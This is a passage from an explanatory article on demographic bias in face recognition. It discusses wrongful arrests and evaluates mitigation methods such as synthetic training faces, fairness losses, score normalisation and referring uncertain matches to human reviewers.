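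The poor search images and the police decisions are the best-documented causes of these arrests. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, concludes that officers treated search results as probable cause when they should have treated them as leads. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, links a string of wrongful arrests to faulty use of the technology and careless investigation. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told Action News Jax that if an officer offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

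Much less is known about the algorithm's part. The software suggested the wrong person in each case, but these accounts don't establish whether the real offender was in the gallery. If the offender was absent, everyone in the gallery was innocent, and a system without a threshold would have returned one of them however well it was trained. If the offender was present, the algorithm ranked somebody else higher, possibly because of the grainy image.

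None of these accounts shows that missing training data caused a wrongful arrest. The large share of Black people among those arrested is consistent with many algorithms' higher false match rates for Black faces, but it could also reflect whose photographs police hold and whom they search for. White people have been wrongfully arrested too. Police jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

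## What reduces the failures?

The experiments with balanced data found that adding photographs of an under-represented kind of face usually reduces the errors on it. But the errors rarely fall to the level for other faces, and for a rare condition there may be few photographs to add. Developers have therefore also tried generating images of the missing faces, changing how networks are trained, and correcting the scores of trained networks. Correcting the scores has produced the largest measured reductions in false matches, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also requires some photographs of the under-represented kind of face.

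### Generating the missing faces

A face generator is a neural network that learns from real photographs to produce pictures of people who don't exist. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three such generators could fill gaps in a training set. By default, the generators produced mostly white people. Of 10,000 people generated with one of them, DCFace, software classified 8,290 as Caucasian and 252 as African.

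The researchers generated more people until each set had 1,250 from each of four groups. They then trained networks on generated people, real people or a mixture, and tested the networks on RFW.

| Training set | People | African | Caucasian | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, balanced | 5,000 | 68.06% | 75.38% | 7.32 |
| DCFace, balanced | 5,000 | 69.98% | 82.21% | 12.23 |
| IDiff-Face, balanced | 5,000 | 71.96% | 81.23% | 9.27 |
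| Real, balanced | 10,000 | 72.68% | 79.35% | 6.67 |
| Half real, half IDiff-Face, balanced | 10,000 | 79.48% | 85.83% | 6.35 |
| Real, unbalanced (CASIA-WebFace) | 10,000 | 87.45% | 93.95% | 6.50 |

Balancing the generated people by group did not make them equally useful for training. With 5,000 people in each set, images from both generators produced a wider gap than real photographs. The mixture improved accuracy for African and Caucasian faces by nearly the same amount, so the gap hardly changed. The unbalanced real collection, in which only 7.4 percent of the people were African, gave much better results on African faces than any balanced set. According to the study's abstract, fairness stayed the same or got worse in nearly all the mixtures. That fits these figures better than the study's more hopeful conclusion does.

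Generated faces have improved since then. According to the review *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), networks trained on a newer artificial set called VariFace did better on RFW than networks trained on CASIA-WebFace. But every training set in the review, real or artificial, favoured Caucasian faces, and networks trained on artificial sets typically did worst on African faces.

The balanced set in *SynthFaces* brought the error ratios between racial groups close to 1, but the network trained on it got only 76.4 percent of pairs right on average over five tests, compared with 93.5 percent for the rival set. Low accuracy also makes the ratios look better. On one test, CPLFW, the network got 67.9 percent of pairs right. If half the pairs are genuine, the false match rate and the false non-match rate (the share of genuine pairs rejected) add up to at least about 64 percent at any threshold. With the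 false match rate fixed at 0.1 percent, the network must have rejected about 64 percent or more of the genuine pairs. Since no group's rejection rate can exceed 100 percent, none could be much more than 1.5 times the overall rate, which makes the measured ratio of 1.003 less impressive.

### Can a generator supply a face it never saw?

The generator in *SynthFaces* uses two networks. The first, trained on about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, produces a new embedding for a requested race, age and sex. The second turns that embedding into a picture. When the researchers requested combinations that were rare among the real faces, many of the generated people looked too much alike. They removed the near-duplicates, which left the ages less evenly represented.

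They also tried Flux.2, an ordinary image generator that works from written descriptions. Naming different demographic groups in the descriptions made the groups much more even. But the individuals became more alike, as the average distance between a face and its nearest neighbour (one minus the cosine of their embeddings) fell from 0.257 to 0.201. For the two-stage generator, this distance was 0.751.

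A generator that starts from a recogniser's embeddings can also inherit the recogniser's blind spots. If two people with a rare condition have nearly the same embedding, the generator can't learn what distinguishes them. To remove duplicates, the researchers also discarded real embeddings with a similarity score above 0.4 to another embedding. In the Down syndrome study, about 1 in 100 pairs of different people with the condition scored that high with the recogniser AdaFace, so a similar filter could discard some of the few real examples.

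Image generators can probably help by showing known people in new poses and lighting. They are much less likely to produce realistic differences among people of a kind missing from their training data. The experiments covered race, age and sex, but none tested a rare facial condition.

### A loss that separates lookalikes

In August 2026 Linghu and colleagues proposed adding a second loss to ArcFace that directly penalises high scores between photographs of different people. For a photograph *a*, it is

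$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\log\frac{e^{s\cos(a,p)}}{\sum_{x \in P \cup N} e^{s\cos(a,x)}}$$

*P* contains the other photographs of the same person in the current training batch, and *N* contains photographs of other people. In the version with the most consistent results, *N* contains only the ten photographs most similar to *a* from those of other people in the same ethnic group. The constant *s* is 64, as in ArcFace.

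Suppose two photographs of the same person have a similarity score of 0.60. A stranger who scores 0.58 against the first photograph adds about 0.25 to the loss, while one who scores 0.40 adds about 0.000003. Training therefore works almost entirely to push the closest lookalikes apart.

The researchers trained a smaller and a larger network on a balanced dataset and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the groups' false match rates were. On RFW, the new loss lowered the coefficient from 0.637 to 0.577 in the smaller network and from 0.879 to 0.637 in the larger one. Both networks also accepted slightly more genuine pairs.

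These figures are based on very few errors. RFW has about 12,000 impostor pairs, so an FMR of 0.1 percent allows only about a dozen false matches. Moving a single false match from one group to another could produce the smaller network's entire improvement. On BFW, a separate collection balanced by ethnicity and sex, the coefficient fell from 0.440 to 0.418 in the smaller network and from 0.641 to 0.344 in the larger one. Both datasets show an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

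The new loss adds less than 1 percent to training time and no computation when the network is used. But it requires an ethnic label for everyone in the training data, and the largest public collections have no reliable ones. It is also hard to apply to rare conditions. The loss can separate two people with Down syndrome only if both appear in the same batch, and a batch of 256 photographs would seldom include two such people unless the developer arranged it.

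### Training without group labels

Methods that need no group labels would be easier to apply to rare faces. One, MixFairFace, mixes the features of different people during training so that the network treats individuals more evenly. In tests by Linghu and colleagues, it made the groups' false non-match rates more equal on RFW with both networks. But on IJB-C, a large collection of everyday images, the smaller network accepted 73.4 percent of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, compared with 90.9 percent for ordinary ArcFace. A second method, which adapts the margin during training, gave no consistent improvement.

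*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses other recorded features, such as a big nose, as stand-ins for sex and age. The method narrowed the gaps between groups in software that guesses facial attributes. The researchers did not test it on face recognition, and a stand-in for a rare condition would still have to appear in the training data.

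### Searching for a fairer network design

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) asked whether some network designs are fairer than others. They trained 29 standard designs on equal numbers of men and women, varying the settings over 355 training runs. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people lay closer to it than a picture of the same person did. They called the difference between the average counts for men and women the rank disparity.

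Among reasonably accurate networks, accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. The correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on the CelebA collection and 0.29 on VGGFace2. A developer who picks the most accurate design may therefore miss a fairer one.

The researchers next automatically searched 729 variants of one design, along with different losses and training settings. On CelebA, one of the resulting networks had an error of 3.22 percent and a disparity of 1.96, compared with 11.30 percent and 4.6 for an ArcFace network. Elsewhere the study gives ArcFace's error as 4.35 percent, so the advantage in accuracy may be much smaller. On VGGFace2, the new design had an error of 3.66 percent and a disparity of 0.23, close to the best existing design's 3.56 percent and 0.27.

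The search compared only men with women, but the new designs also did better than existing ones on tests of race and age, which makes it less likely that they merely suited one test. They were still less accurate than ordinary ArcFace networks, reaching at most 96.6 percent on LFW, where ArcFace networks now reach 99.7 percent. Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in network designs. Their results show that design matters, but they never left a group out of training, so it is unknown whether a better design could make up for missing faces.

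### Correcting the scores

A developer can also leave the network as it is and correct its scores. In score normalisation, the software subtracts the mean impostor score μ of the relevant group and divides by the standard deviation σ:

$$s' = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the invented example, impostor scores have a mean of 0 for familiar faces and 0.10 for crowded ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.06. Normalisation turns a score of 0.25 into 4.2 for a familiar pair and 2.5 for a crowded pair. A threshold of 3.33 on the normalised scale corresponds to an original score of 0.20 for familiar faces and 0.30 for crowded ones. Normalisation therefore has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group, which *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) proposes doing directly.

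If the operator raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 for the crowded group alone, that group's false matches fall from 478 to 4 per 10,000 impostor pairs, the same as for familiar faces. But its false non-matches rise from 2 to 62 per 10,000 genuine pairs, while familiar faces still have 2. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) counts a system as fair only if groups share both error rates at a given threshold. Neither the shared threshold nor the separate ones meet that standard here, because changing a threshold can't make the network better at telling the crowded group's genuine pairs from its impostor pairs.

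Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, found the same trade-off in real networks. Aligning the groups' impostor scores narrowed the gaps in the FMR but widened those in the FNMR. They combined both kinds of error into one measure of inequality, which is 1 when all groups have equal rates. For ethnic groups in VGGFace2, one form of normalisation lowered this measure from 4.01 to 1.36 in one network but raised it from 1.84 to 2.16 in another. The share of genuine pairs accepted hardly changed in either network.

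Normalisation needs only a mean and a standard deviation, which a developer can estimate from fairly few people. For people with Down syndrome, normalisation would probably work well with AdaFace, whose scores roughly follow a normal curve. It would leave too many false matches in the two commercial systems, whose scores don't follow that curve.

### Correcting scores without asking for a group

Bultygov and colleagues correct each similarity score according to how tightly the nearest faces in their reference set cluster around the two new faces. If two pairs have the same cosine similarity, the pair from the more crowded region gets a lower corrected score. The method requires no retraining of the network, and a faster version adds less than 2 percent to comparison time.

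With one threshold for everyone, one network falsely matched African pairs 8.8 times as often as Caucasian pairs before the correction and 0.9 times as often after it. The ratio for Asian pairs fell from 7.7 to 0.4, an overcorrection. In the strongest network, the ratio for African pairs fell from 6.7 to 1.7. At a fixed false match rate within each group, that network accepted almost exactly as many genuine pairs as before the correction.

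The strength of the correction depends on how many neighbours the method uses. In the first network, using ten neighbours would have cut the African rate to 0.03 times the Caucasian rate, while using 1,024 would have left it at 4.9 times. The researchers chose 128 after comparing results on the same benchmark, so the method may correct too much or too little elsewhere. On a second benchmark, the Asian rate in another network fell only from 5.3 to 3.1 times the Caucasian rate.

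Most of the benefit appeared only when the reference set had equal numbers of people from each race and sex. This probably limits the method for rare faces. If the reference set includes nobody with Down syndrome, the nearest reference faces may not be especially crowded, so the high scores would remain.

### Objections to sorting people into groups

Separate thresholds require somebody to record or guess each person's group. Majumdar and colleagues point out that some countries forbid the disclosure of sensitive information such as race or sex. People may also object to a system that records their race to hold them to a stricter threshold. A threshold for people with Down syndrome would mean storing a medical diagnosis for use at a passport gate. Supporters can reply that a single threshold also treats people unequally, though less visibly, because it makes some of them easier to impersonate.

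Labels can also be wrong or hard to assign. Linghu and colleagues removed fewer than 30 people from VGGFace2 whose ethnicity they couldn't determine, but a border agency can't leave travellers out. Accuracy varies widely among people with the same label, so a single threshold for the group may be too strict for some and too lax for others. A continuous scale, like the one *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* proposes for training data, would avoid sharp boundaries, but the system would still have to place each face on it.

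Linghu and colleagues take the group from the enrolment record, so the system doesn't have to classify the person at the gate. If that person is an impostor, the system applies the passport owner's threshold.

Dropping the labels would avoid the need to record anyone's race. *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020) automatically groups similar embeddings into clusters and adjusts scores with a separate threshold for each cluster. When Linghu and colleagues tested this approach on ethnic groups in VGGFace2, inequality stayed at about 4.0 in one network and rose from 2.4 to 5.0 in another. The density correction worked much better in its own tests, but it still used software that guesses race and sex to build the reference set.

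### Declining to decide

A system can also pass a case to a person or another check instead of deciding it. The simplest rule is to refer pairs that score near the threshold. In the invented example, suppose the system rejects pairs below 0.20, accepts those at 0.30 or above, and refers everything in between. Of the 478 false matches among crowded faces, it would refer 474 and accept 4. It would also refer about 60 of every 10,000 genuine pairs.

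This rule works without any check for whether a face is unfamiliar, but only because the crowding in the example is mild. One commercial system in the Down syndrome study would have to send every score between 0.30 and 0.80 to a reviewer, probably including scores from many ordinary genuine pairs.

When crowding is that strong, refusal helps only if some other signal can identify the unfamiliar faces. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.20 makes 100,000 impostor comparisons, 1,000 of which involve crowded faces. It would produce about 42 false matches among familiar faces and 48 among crowded ones. If it used a signal that responds only to blur, it might refuse 5 percent of both kinds and prevent 4 or 5 of the 90 false matches. If it used a signal that led it to refuse 5 percent of familiar faces and 60 percent of crowded ones, it would prevent about 31.

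Image quality scores probably act like the blur signal, since they were almost the same for people with Down syndrome as for celebrities. They are better suited to preventing false non-matches, which, according to NIST, depend strongly on image quality. Local density may be a better signal for false matches. Bultygov and colleagues suggest using it as an indicator of bias, but they did not test it as a reason to refuse, and it would again require reference faces of the right kind.

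A signal that works can burden the people it is meant to protect. In the example, 60 percent of the crowded group's genuine users would also need another check, twelve times the rate for everyone else. Some of them may be the same people whom e-gates and banking apps already turn away. The FNMR would not include these extra checks if it covered only the comparisons that the system decided, so an operator should report how often the system refuses to decide for each group, alongside the errors. Reviewers can also make mistakes, since people without special training accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches.

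The harm a refusal causes depends on how people use the system. A phone's owner can type a passcode, but a traveller may have to wait for an officer, and a bank customer may lose access to their money. In a police search, refusing to name a candidate may deprive investigators of a lead, but it can also keep an innocent person from becoming a suspect. Refusal is therefore easiest to justify in police searches, provided officers don't treat a search that returns no candidate as evidence that the offender is not in the database.
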